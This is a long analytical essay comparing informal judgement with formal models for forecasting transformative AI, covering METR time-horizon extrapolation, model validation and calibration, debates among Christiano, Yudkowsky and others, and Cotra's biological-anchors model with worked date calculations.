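# Informal judgement and formal models in forecasting transformative AI: what each can and cannot validate

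## How do formal and informal forecasts differ, and what does it mean to validate one?

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Readers kept taking the term to mean a smaller change, so Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

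That specifies how large the change would be, but not what form it would take. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what it would mean in practice for advances in AI to cause a change that large. Most forecasters therefore predict a narrower milestone that people could recognise when it happens, such as an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, and then argue that the transformation would follow from it.

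A formal model is a forecast written as equations or code, so that anyone who enters the same inputs gets the same output. An informal model is a forecaster's mostly unwritten understanding of how things work, which they apply by judgement. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight describes informal forecasting as thinking hard and making up some numbers, and formal forecasting as thinking hard, making up a model, making up some numbers, and plugging them into the model.

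### From bare judgement to simulation

Forecasts are hard to sort into formal and informal because they lie on a scale between the two.

In the most informal forecasts, a person reads the arguments, weighs them and names a year. Surveys collect many such answers, which can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by staff, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

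A slightly more formal approach is to draw the judgement on a graph. dynomight plotted past measurements of AI performance, drew 50 curves by hand to represent 50 plausible futures, and counted how many had reached a given threshold by a given year. When the threshold was completing tasks that take a person a month, at 80% reliability, half the curves had reached it by 2032, and 6% still had not by 2050. Every curve is a guess, but other people can repeat the count or exclude curves they find implausible.

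Trend extrapolation fits a line to past data and extends it, using a rule in place of informal judgement. Sargent, an engineer at Syracuse University who has written for decades on how to check simulations, would call this an empirical model because it comes purely from data. He contrasts it with a structural model, which contains the logical and causal relationships of the system.

Simulations of AI progress are structural models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one with separate terms for computing power, human labour and the help that AI gives to AI research. The group runs it many times with different parameter values. The group says that only some of these values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Eli Lifland, one of the developers, also uses judgement to adjust the result. With his preferred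 parameters, the model's median arrival date for an automated coder (an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff) is late 2030. His own median is mid-2032, mainly because he expects the model to contain mistakes he has not found and because it omits possible data shortages. This is an all-things-considered forecast, meaning one that a person endorses after correcting a model for what it omits.

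All forecasts, from informal to formal, rely on judgement, but a formal model lets an outsider find a guess, change it and see how far the forecast date moves.

### The time horizon, and a forecast in one line

Many of these forecasts, including dynomight's curves, start from the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

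Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. One task of 56 minutes asks for a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples; one of eight hours asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. They then ran each AI on each task about eight times and fitted a curve:

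P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket equals zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

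The term "time horizon" misleads people, because the two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need, and the AI is usually much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

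If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, a forecast needs one line:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The number of doublings needed to reach the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current horizon. The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 60 minutes using Time Horizon 1.1, a task suite enlarged to 228 tasks. If the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, the ratio is 167. Since log₂ 167 is about 7.4, the forecast places the threshold about 7.4 doublings after February 2025. How long that takes depends on which of METR's doubling times one accepts.

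| Doubling time | Data behind it | Date for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues: original suite, models from 2019 to early 2025 | May 2029 |
| 196 days | Time Horizon 1.1, with older estimates for models before 2023 | February 2029 |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | October 2027 |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | December 2026 |

The top and bottom rows differ by two and a half years, and the formula doesn't determine which row to use. METR supplied all four rates, but choosing one means deciding whether the speed-up since 2024 is a lasting change or a chance run of fast progress.

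The threshold is also a judgement. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also drew on the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks in general would exceed humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. These reasons are sensible, but a year would also be a reasonable threshold. Choosing it would add 3.6 doublings, which would take about two more years at the slow rate or ten and a half months at the fast one.

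### Four ways to check it

Whether a model is valid is several questions, and *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) separates four of them. Verification checks whether the program does what its description says. Data validity means that the data are adequate and correct, which for a forecast means that the inputs are supported. Operational validation, which this report calls empirical validation, compares the model's output with the behaviour of the real system. Conceptual model validation checks whether the model is conceptually correct, meaning that its theories and assumptions are right and its structure is reasonable for its purpose.

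He insists on the phrase "for the purpose". A model can be good enough for one use and useless for another, so its builders should decide how much error is acceptable before they start, or very early on. Someone who wanted to know in 2025 whether AI would be able to do month-long software tasks within five years gets the same answer from every row of the table, but someone planning next year's budget gets different answers from different rows.

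**Verification.** The example passes easily because anyone with a calculator can redo it. But its inputs come from a much longer calculation, which has failed verification. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. A starting value 20% lower would delay the forecast by only about a third of a doubling, or 67 days at the slow rate. But a correction that mostly affects recent models also flattens the trend, and METR calculated the 89-day figure before making the correction.

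The 60-minute starting value has a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, which moves the slow forecast by only about six months either way because the logarithm shrinks errors in the starting value. It does not shrink errors in the doubling time. The interval around the 207-day estimate runs from 166 to 240 days, which spreads the forecast date from July 2028 to the start of 2030.

The 89-day rate has weaker support. It uses only models since 2024, and the original suite had given 109 days for the same period. It also relies on long tasks, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the rest were estimated. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 were advancing. If the estimates for long tasks are all off in the same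 direction, the apparent speed-up could be partly an artefact.

**Empirical validation.** The best test of a forecast uses observations that played no part in making it. For a while, the limits of METR's own measurements made this test difficult. From May 2026 its tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 89-day line had already passed 16 hours that February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the update's main findings that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

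Suppose that means 40 hours at 50% success. For a model released in early September 2026, as Astra was, the 207-day line gives about six and a half hours, which is too low by a factor of six, and the 89-day line gives about 76 hours, which is too high by a factor of two. Going from 40 hours to 167 by mid-December would require two more doublings in a little over three months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take until around April 2027.

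This comparison is rough because the figure is second-hand and the update uses a changed set of tasks. One of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) also warns, in a note on its limits, that the error on a single model's horizon has typically been a factor of two each way, and more for recent models. So the evidence counts heavily against the 207-day line as a guide to 2026 and only mildly against the 89-day one. Informal judgements can be tested in the same way whenever they include a measurable number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher finds that software forecasts only a month old were much too conservative.

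**Conceptual correctness.** Even if a model reached 167 hours on exactly the predicted day, that would not by itself show that transformative AI had arrived. Kwa and colleagues say only that they cannot rule this out, and they note that their forecast covers only software tasks. The METR note adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long human work involves other people.

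The November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that real work is messier than the benchmark, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

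If the transformation depends on the kind of judgement that these models lack, a formula whose only variable is the software horizon can correctly predict when the horizon will reach a given length without predicting when the transformation will happen. Steady doubling is also a conceptual assumption, and some forecasters instead expect each doubling to come faster than the last, which would produce a superexponential curve. It is disputed whether a formal model could ever settle such questions on its own.

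Sargent writes that when nobody can observe a system, modellers usually cannot reach a very high degree of confidence in a model of it. They can still explore the model's outputs and compare them with those of other valid models. Transformative AI has not happened, so forecasters have no data on the final step of their forecasts, though they have some on the earlier steps. Sargent also prefers that somebody other than the developers decide whether a model is valid, but Sarma and colleagues report that neither of the two compute-based models they examine had undergone systematic independent replication or adversarial testing.

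### Calibration and scoring

People's probabilities need a different test, one that uses many forecasts, because a forecaster who gives 70% to an event is not refuted when it fails to happen. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events given 70% occur, and likewise at every other level. Someone who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain will be calibrated but won't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules therefore also reward probabilities close to 0 or 1 when they turn out right. A common one, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecaster who privately believes q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so forecasters get their best expected score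 by stating what they believe.

A date such as "May 2029" can be scored this way only if the forecaster attaches probabilities to it. The larger problem is that transformative AI can arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues credit the forecasting platform Metaculus with strong calibration on resolved questions, but caution that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

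### The dispute

One side wants forecasts that outsiders can examine in detail. Sarma and colleagues ask for scrutiny of AI models comparable to what climate models receive, and the AI Futures Project defends its simulation as a way to weigh openly the considerations that would otherwise stay in its members' heads. The other side holds that good forecasts depend on judgement, which can take account of more than any set of equations can. dynomight would trust a simulation to forecast the climate, because scientists understand the rules, but would trust a talented human to forecast the number of nuclear-armed states, because a simulation would have to cover most of world politics and an error anywhere could have serious consequences. On this view, AI progress looks more like the second case. In practice the two sides overlap. Lifland uses his judgement to shift his own model's forecast by more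 than a year, and dynomight offers the hand-drawn curves as a file that anyone can download and edit.

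## How does informal judgement produce a forecast, and how does it handle exceptions?

Informal judgement follows steps even when nobody writes them down. In dynomight's example, a forecaster wants to know how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105. The number has risen by nine over the last 80 years, so a first guess based only on that record is about 18. The forecaster then asks what could make the next 80 years different. Other governments might follow North Korea's example, or chemical methods of enriching uranium might become practical. The forecaster guesses how much each possibility should change the estimate, then settles on an answer, preferably a range with probabilities.

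Someone forecasting transformative AI does much the same. They collect considerations, such as the trend in time horizons, the money going into training and the opinions of other researchers, and decide how much weight to give each. They look for similar cases in the history of technology, ask whether anything about AI makes the comparison misleading, and give a year or a probability distribution over years. Other people usually see only this final forecast. The psychologists Grove and Meehl, who compared this kind of judgement with formulas, describe it as an "in the head" method in which the judge reaches a conclusion "(somehow)".

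In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated how comparisons and exceptions fit together. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, an American about whom we know nothing else, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Few people do, so we can put the chance below 10%. If we learn that she loves Halloween, the chance goes up a little. If she runs a haunted house every year, it goes up a lot. The first estimate is based entirely on other people, and facts about Alice then adjust it. AI forecasters can start from different comparisons or disagree about how much a new fact should change their estimates.

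### The broken leg

The best argument for judgement is that it can use facts that formulas leave out. The psychologist Paul E. Meehl gave the standard example. A formula gives a person a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and then the forecaster learns that this person has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but any sensible forecaster would see at once that the leg matters more than all the other factors combined and would lower the estimate.

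A halt to AI training would be a comparable case. The one-line forecast in the previous section uses only the current time horizon, the threshold and the doubling time. If the major governments agreed to stop all training of new frontier models for two years, none of those three numbers would change, and the formula would still give the same date. A person would move the date back by about two years, perhaps a bit less if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

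An exhausted data source is a harder case than the halt, which anyone can confirm and whose effect is obvious. Suppose developers have used nearly all the good text on the internet. A forecaster might conclude that progress is about to slow, but that depends on how much recent progress came from more text, and on whether developers can replace it, for example with data that AI systems generate. The forecaster therefore needs a theory of AI progress to get from the shortage to a date, and other people could reasonably reject that theory.

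Most exceptions that people raise about AI look more like the data shortage than the halt. Meehl thought that his fellow psychologists also rarely have information as clear as a broken leg, and so rarely have good grounds to overrule a valid formula. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, add that formulas usually do at least as well as experts at social prediction when both have the same evidence, although someone who knows about a broken leg has more evidence than the formula.

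The freedom to make exceptions also lets forecasters explain away any failure. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI by 2030 and is wrong. There will have been a chip shortage, a lawsuit or a change of government that nobody foresaw, and the forecaster can say that the reasoning was sound and this event was the broken leg. Something unusual happens every year, so the excuse is always available. An exception deserves credit only if the forecaster identified it before the outcome and said how far it moved the forecast. Modellers can make excuses too, but they have to change an equation or a parameter to do it, and other people can compare the two versions.

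In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that forecasters learn from experience which exceptions to take seriously. The essay is a series of imagined arguments about forecasts that compare computers with brains. One character suggests that such forecasts may be far too low because general intelligence might require simulating every neurotransmitter. Another suggests that slow chemical changes inside neurons might do more of the brain's computing than people assume. Yudkowsky dismisses the first idea but treats the second as a surprise that could happen. When a critic protests that the two sound equally plausible, he replies that he can tell them apart because he has often seen himself and others proved wrong and has learned what that tends to look like.

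He may well be right that such a sense exists, since practitioners in many fields seem to have one. But he says he doesn't know how to pass it on in writing. A reader who lacks it can't check his reasoning and has to decide whether to trust him.

### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

Forecasters usually face many considerations that point in different directions, rather than one exceptional fact that settles the question. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways to handle them in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model of the question, makes a best guess about each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person draws a conclusion from each of several perspectives and weighs the conclusions against each other, limiting the influence of any perspective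 that may be badly mistaken or incomplete.

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking don't correspond exactly to formal and informal forecasting. Both can include calculations, and people can follow a single chain of reasoning in their heads. Still, the one-line forecast is pure sequence thinking, while someone who gives some weight to that trend, some to surveys and some to the slow spread of earlier technologies is doing cluster thinking.

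Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces both figures to allow for doubts. He cuts the vaccination figure by 50% twice, which divides it by 4. He cuts the space figure successively by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which divides it by 8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original figure was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach when the benefit includes all the people who might one day live in space. Cluster thinking prevents this by capping the weight of uncertain arguments. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

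His main worry about sequence thinking is that one wrong step can ruin the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the result is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. A forecast of AI can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that horizons keep doubling, that they measure the right skill, and that this skill is enough to automate research.

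This seems right to me as a criticism of long chains, but it supports informal forecasts of AI less than one might expect. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguishes from correct beliefs. Someone can choose the vaccination charity without working out how likely space colonisation is, but a forecaster has to produce a probability. Cluster thinking also tends to go with what he calls regression to normality, meaning that stranger conclusions need stronger support. This requirement is a sensible precaution, but a world transformed by AI is a strange conclusion, so it would push forecasts later even if the evidence for an early date were fairly good. He also credits sequence thinking with producing the deep understanding people need to predict radically unfamiliar situations, which is what forecasters of transformative AI are trying to do.

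Helen Toner, a reader of Karnofsky's post, pointed out that cluster thinking looks very similar to rationalisation, where a person who loses one argument brings up another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are often hard to tell apart and said that he had mistaken each for the other. Nick Beckstead, another reader, was at least as worried about doing it himself. If he had ten arguments for a view, he could lose one and feel reassured by the other nine. He suggested re-examining the rest whenever one argument is seriously weakened. That would help an honest forecaster, but nobody else could tell whether the forecaster had done it.

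Robert Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but fails worst when a single insight matters far more than everything else. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought his method could also do well on average. For AI timelines, the candidate insight is that AI systems will speed up AI research. If that is correct, it could affect the date more than all the other considerations combined, and a forecaster who caps its weight because it is speculative will predict a date that is much too late.

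### All things considered

Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, proposed putting numbers on charitable projects whose benefits are hard to measure. A commenter named Gavin replied with a related defence of intuition. He said that intuition is "all-things-considered", while formal models are only "some-things-considered", though he didn't think this made it superior to a model. He thought its main use was as a smell test. When a model's answer feels wrong, the feeling prompts someone to look for what the model left out.

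People use intuition to correct models, as Eli Lifland did when he set his own forecast later than his model's. They can also check a model against data or other models, so Gavin overstates the case when he calls the smell test the only defence against model error. Sempere reports that Gavin also told him people are bad at overriding a poor model with their better intuitions. If so, the smell test will often fail to correct poor models. Sempere answered that funders would need people skilled at combining models with intuition, and that calculations only have to be better than whatever people would otherwise have used.

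Even an "all things considered" forecast draws only on what the forecaster has read and happens to remember, and it probably gives vivid or recent facts too much weight. A model leaves out more, but its omissions are easier to find. Lifland could say that his model has no term for data shortages because he could check its list of terms. People can't check their own intuitions, or anyone else's, in the same way.

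Yudkowsky takes the preference for intuition furthest. In the same 2021 essay, he writes that he has avoided putting probabilities on his feelings about AI dates for fear that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He considers naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, and he worries about how talk of AI dates affects people's mental health. Stating a number might do harm, since someone who has written down 40% by 2035 may start defending the 40% and forget the half-formed considerations behind it.

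The drawback is that other people can learn very little from Yudkowsky. He concedes that his behaviour seems to imply a median forecast well before 2050, but medians of 2027 and 2042 would both fit that description. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander found few numbers from Yudkowsky beyond even odds on 2030, which Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously.

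Yudkowsky was firmer about direction, saying that Open Philanthropy's 2020 report, which had a median of 2052 for transformative AI, put it too late. Alexander accepts in his 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but it counts equally in favour of anyone else who expected AI sooner, for whatever reason.

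His essay also contains a good argument against his own reticence. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level was 2020, and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He now credits his younger self with being plainly wrong in a way he could notice, unlike forecasters who protect themselves with very wide distributions. He could be plainly wrong only because he had given specific years.

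### Does an unwritten model predict anything?

The discussion in which Shah described Alice's skeleton took place between 23 September and 2 October 2021, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The participants argued about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or through a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected gradual improvement, as with most technologies. Yudkowsky thought that researchers were still missing large insights and that progress could be very fast once somebody found them. Neither had written his view as a model, and each had trouble seeing what the other's view predicted.

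Shah started from a base rate. If roughly one technology in 20 has a sudden large impact, he would begin at about 5% for AI, and he saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that figure. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought the base rate was irrelevant because humans had already taken over the world through general intelligence. He thought worrying about other technologies was like fearing that a bookshop won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. The researcher Richard Ngo thought Bensinger was underrating history, which can also show how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones.

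So the dispute about base rates depended on whether human-level AI is an exception. Shah said he would change his estimate if he thought general intelligence was different in kind from what neural networks already do.

Yudkowsky offered Steve Jobs as a counterexample to gradualism. He thought that because billions of people share nearly the same design, a gradualist should have expected Jobs to find a successor at least 90% as good as himself. By Yudkowsky's account, Jobs looked for such a successor and didn't find one.

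Christiano replied that other technologies are a much closer comparison for AI. He said he used a very simple method, expecting future progress in a field to resemble its past progress. Batteries, solar panels and robots almost always have unremarkable years, so he thought Yudkowsky must also predict unremarkable years for them, and he could not see what rule made AI different. In an earlier exchange, recorded by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he had asked Yudkowsky for a "mental prediction" of how the quality of chess engines had changed over time. This is a sensible way to test an unwritten model, because anyone can look up the answer.

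Yudkowsky still did not understand why the rule should cover technologies but not chief executives. He asked how, without a clear answer, the rule differed from the claim that a coin always lands heads on "Heady occasions", when we identify them partly by checking how the coin landed.

This is the broken-leg problem again, and it applies to Yudkowsky too. Karnofsky, who also took part, said that if he gave a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance, he didn't know how to avoid giving more than 5% to countless start-ups with plausible stories about revolutionising their industries. He noted that the investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving them.

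The evidence was also weaker than it first appeared. When Ngo asked how Yudkowsky knew that Jobs had searched hard for a successor, Yudkowsky turned out to be relying on his memory of what Beckstead had just told him in person. A claim like this can strongly influence an informal forecast without anyone asking where it came from.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave the best answer to the coin argument by making the reasoning more formal and using data on incomes, market shares and lead times. Measured abilities have known distributions, and people near the top on several only loosely related traits are extremely rare. The data also suggest that leading technologies are usually months to a few years ahead of their rivals. Jobs could therefore be almost irreplaceable while technology still improves fairly smoothly, and nobody has to decide after the fact which cases count.

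People can make predictions from unwritten models. Christiano predicted that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew, and he was willing to have this count against his view if it proved wrong. But only the person who holds an unwritten model can reliably work out what it predicts. Nate Soares of MIRI noticed that whenever one side tried to apply the other's view, it got absurd results about Steve Jobs or start-ups, and the other side said that the view implied no such thing. With a model in code, people can at least agree on what it predicts before they argue about whether to believe it.

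### Fifty hand-drawn curves

The 50 curves dynomight drew (see the previous section) make an informal forecast easier to share. He counted them for three task lengths, all at 80% success.

| Task length | Curves that reach it by 2050 | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 94% | 2032.3 | 2028.7 to 2039.3 |
| One year | 88% | 2034.8 | 2029.5 to 2041.4 |
| Ten years | 54% | 2037.7 | 2029.2 to 2045.0 |

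In the bottom row, only 54% of the curves reach ten-year tasks by 2050, yet the 90th percentile is 2045, so the percentiles must leave out the curves that don't get there by 2050. Including all 50 curves would hardly change the one-month row and would move the one-year median only somewhat later than 2034.8, but it would move the ten-year median from 2037 to after 2045. Readers can notice this because dynomight published the counts rather than just saying that ten-year tasks felt like 2037 or so.

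The curves can also be wrong. If the pace reported from METR's November 2026 update continues, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% ones, AI would reach one-month tasks around the end of 2027, earlier than on at least nine-tenths of his curves. So far his judgement looks too cautious, though the pace may not last.

Drawing doesn't remove the usual weaknesses of judgement. Someone who draws 50 curves may spread them evenly across everything that seems possible, instead of drawing more where they think the future is more likely to fall. Each curve also shows what the forecaster thinks will happen but not why, so a reader who disagrees with a curve that flattens in 2031 can't tell whether it flattens because of data, money or something else.

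dynomight still prefers this to the time-horizon model behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He thinks that mathematics beats intuition when two conditions hold: the thing being forecast follows rules that people understand well, and those rules produce complicated behaviour. Without the rules, nobody can build a reliable simulation, and if the behaviour is simple, nobody needs one. His ideal case is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules and produce endlessly complex patterns. His worst case is the probability that Jesus Christ will return next year.

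By that standard, he finds that the AI 2027 horizon model gains little from its mathematics, because it basically forecasts how fast one number will rise. He adds that the mathematics makes the forecast look weaker than it is. Anyone who accepts that artificial general intelligence is imminent once AI can do year-long tasks at 80% reliability should expect it soon unless the trend slows, even if the equations contain a mistake.

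His conditions count against models of AI less than this verdict suggests. He allows that a modeller who doesn't know the rules can model uncertainty about them instead. He also lists several things that could change the curve, including the supply of data, the price of computing power, the pace of new algorithms and investors' willingness to keep paying. These may all affect one another and respond to AI progress. A person drawing the curve with a pencil has to guess their combined effect all at once, and dynomight agrees that a formal model could work through the combinations much better than a human brain.

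## How does a formal model turn assumptions into a date?

A formal model combines separate guesses about each thing that drives AI progress and calculates what they imply together. The best-known early model of transformative AI comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is usually called Bio Anchors. When she shared it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" because she had mostly worked on the structure.

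Cotra asked in which year an AI project could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. A 2022 summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI divides her method into two questions: how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and how quickly the amount that someone can afford grows. She measured computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

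She focused on computation because it seemed to limit progress more than anything else. Many successful methods had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them work well. Training computation had also grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012, a figure that later caused many of the problems with the forecast.

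### Six anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She gave six answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
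| Short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback comes within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network needs if it has one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

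The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lifetime anchor also implied a substantial chance that a system trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI, would already be transformative.

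The four anchors in between use a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length

The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, at a rate that Cotra took from machine-learning theory and experiments. The horizon length is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better. A subjective second is the time the system takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. When a system predicts the next word of a text, the prediction can be checked immediately, but when it runs a company, it might take months to tell whether a decision was good, so each lesson takes far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion.

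### From a quantity to a year

Three trends then make the required computation affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based that ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

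A simplified calculation shows how these numbers produce a date. It uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, and assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years. The requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP then falls to a quarter of that by 2025, or about 8 × 10³³. For illustration, I assume that the largest training run of 2025 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number that is a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020. The requirement is then about 75 million times larger than that run, a gap of 26.2 doublings.

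Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Higher spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, and lower prices and better algorithms add 0.4 each. The total is 1.3 doublings, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

date = 2025 + 26.2 / 1.3 ≈ 2045

The ceiling on spending delays the date a little. If the 2025 run cost $1 billion and the ceiling is $300 billion, about 1% of the American economy today, spending stops doubling around 2041. After that, growth comes only from falling prices and better algorithms, at 0.8 doublings a year, and the date becomes 2047.

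Cotra's full model does this with a distribution for each anchor and combines the results according to their weights. It gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because something unforeseen, such as regulation, could get in the way. She also thought it understated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

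### How the inputs turned out

Scott Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten compares these inputs with what happened. He takes the numbers from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data in 2025 to update a later model. On these figures, the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This looks like a slip, since 3.6 is his figure for growth in computation alone. Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.5, so her forecast of growth was further off than he says.

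Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how far the output moves. On the simplified path, without the spending ceiling, it gives these dates:

| Change to the inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Short horizon instead of medium | 2039 |
| Long horizon instead of medium | 2052 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient every 16 months | 2040 |
| Algorithms 3.0 times as efficient every year | 2033 |
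| Computation growing 3.6-fold a year | 2037 |
| Both of Epoch AI's growth rates | 2031 |

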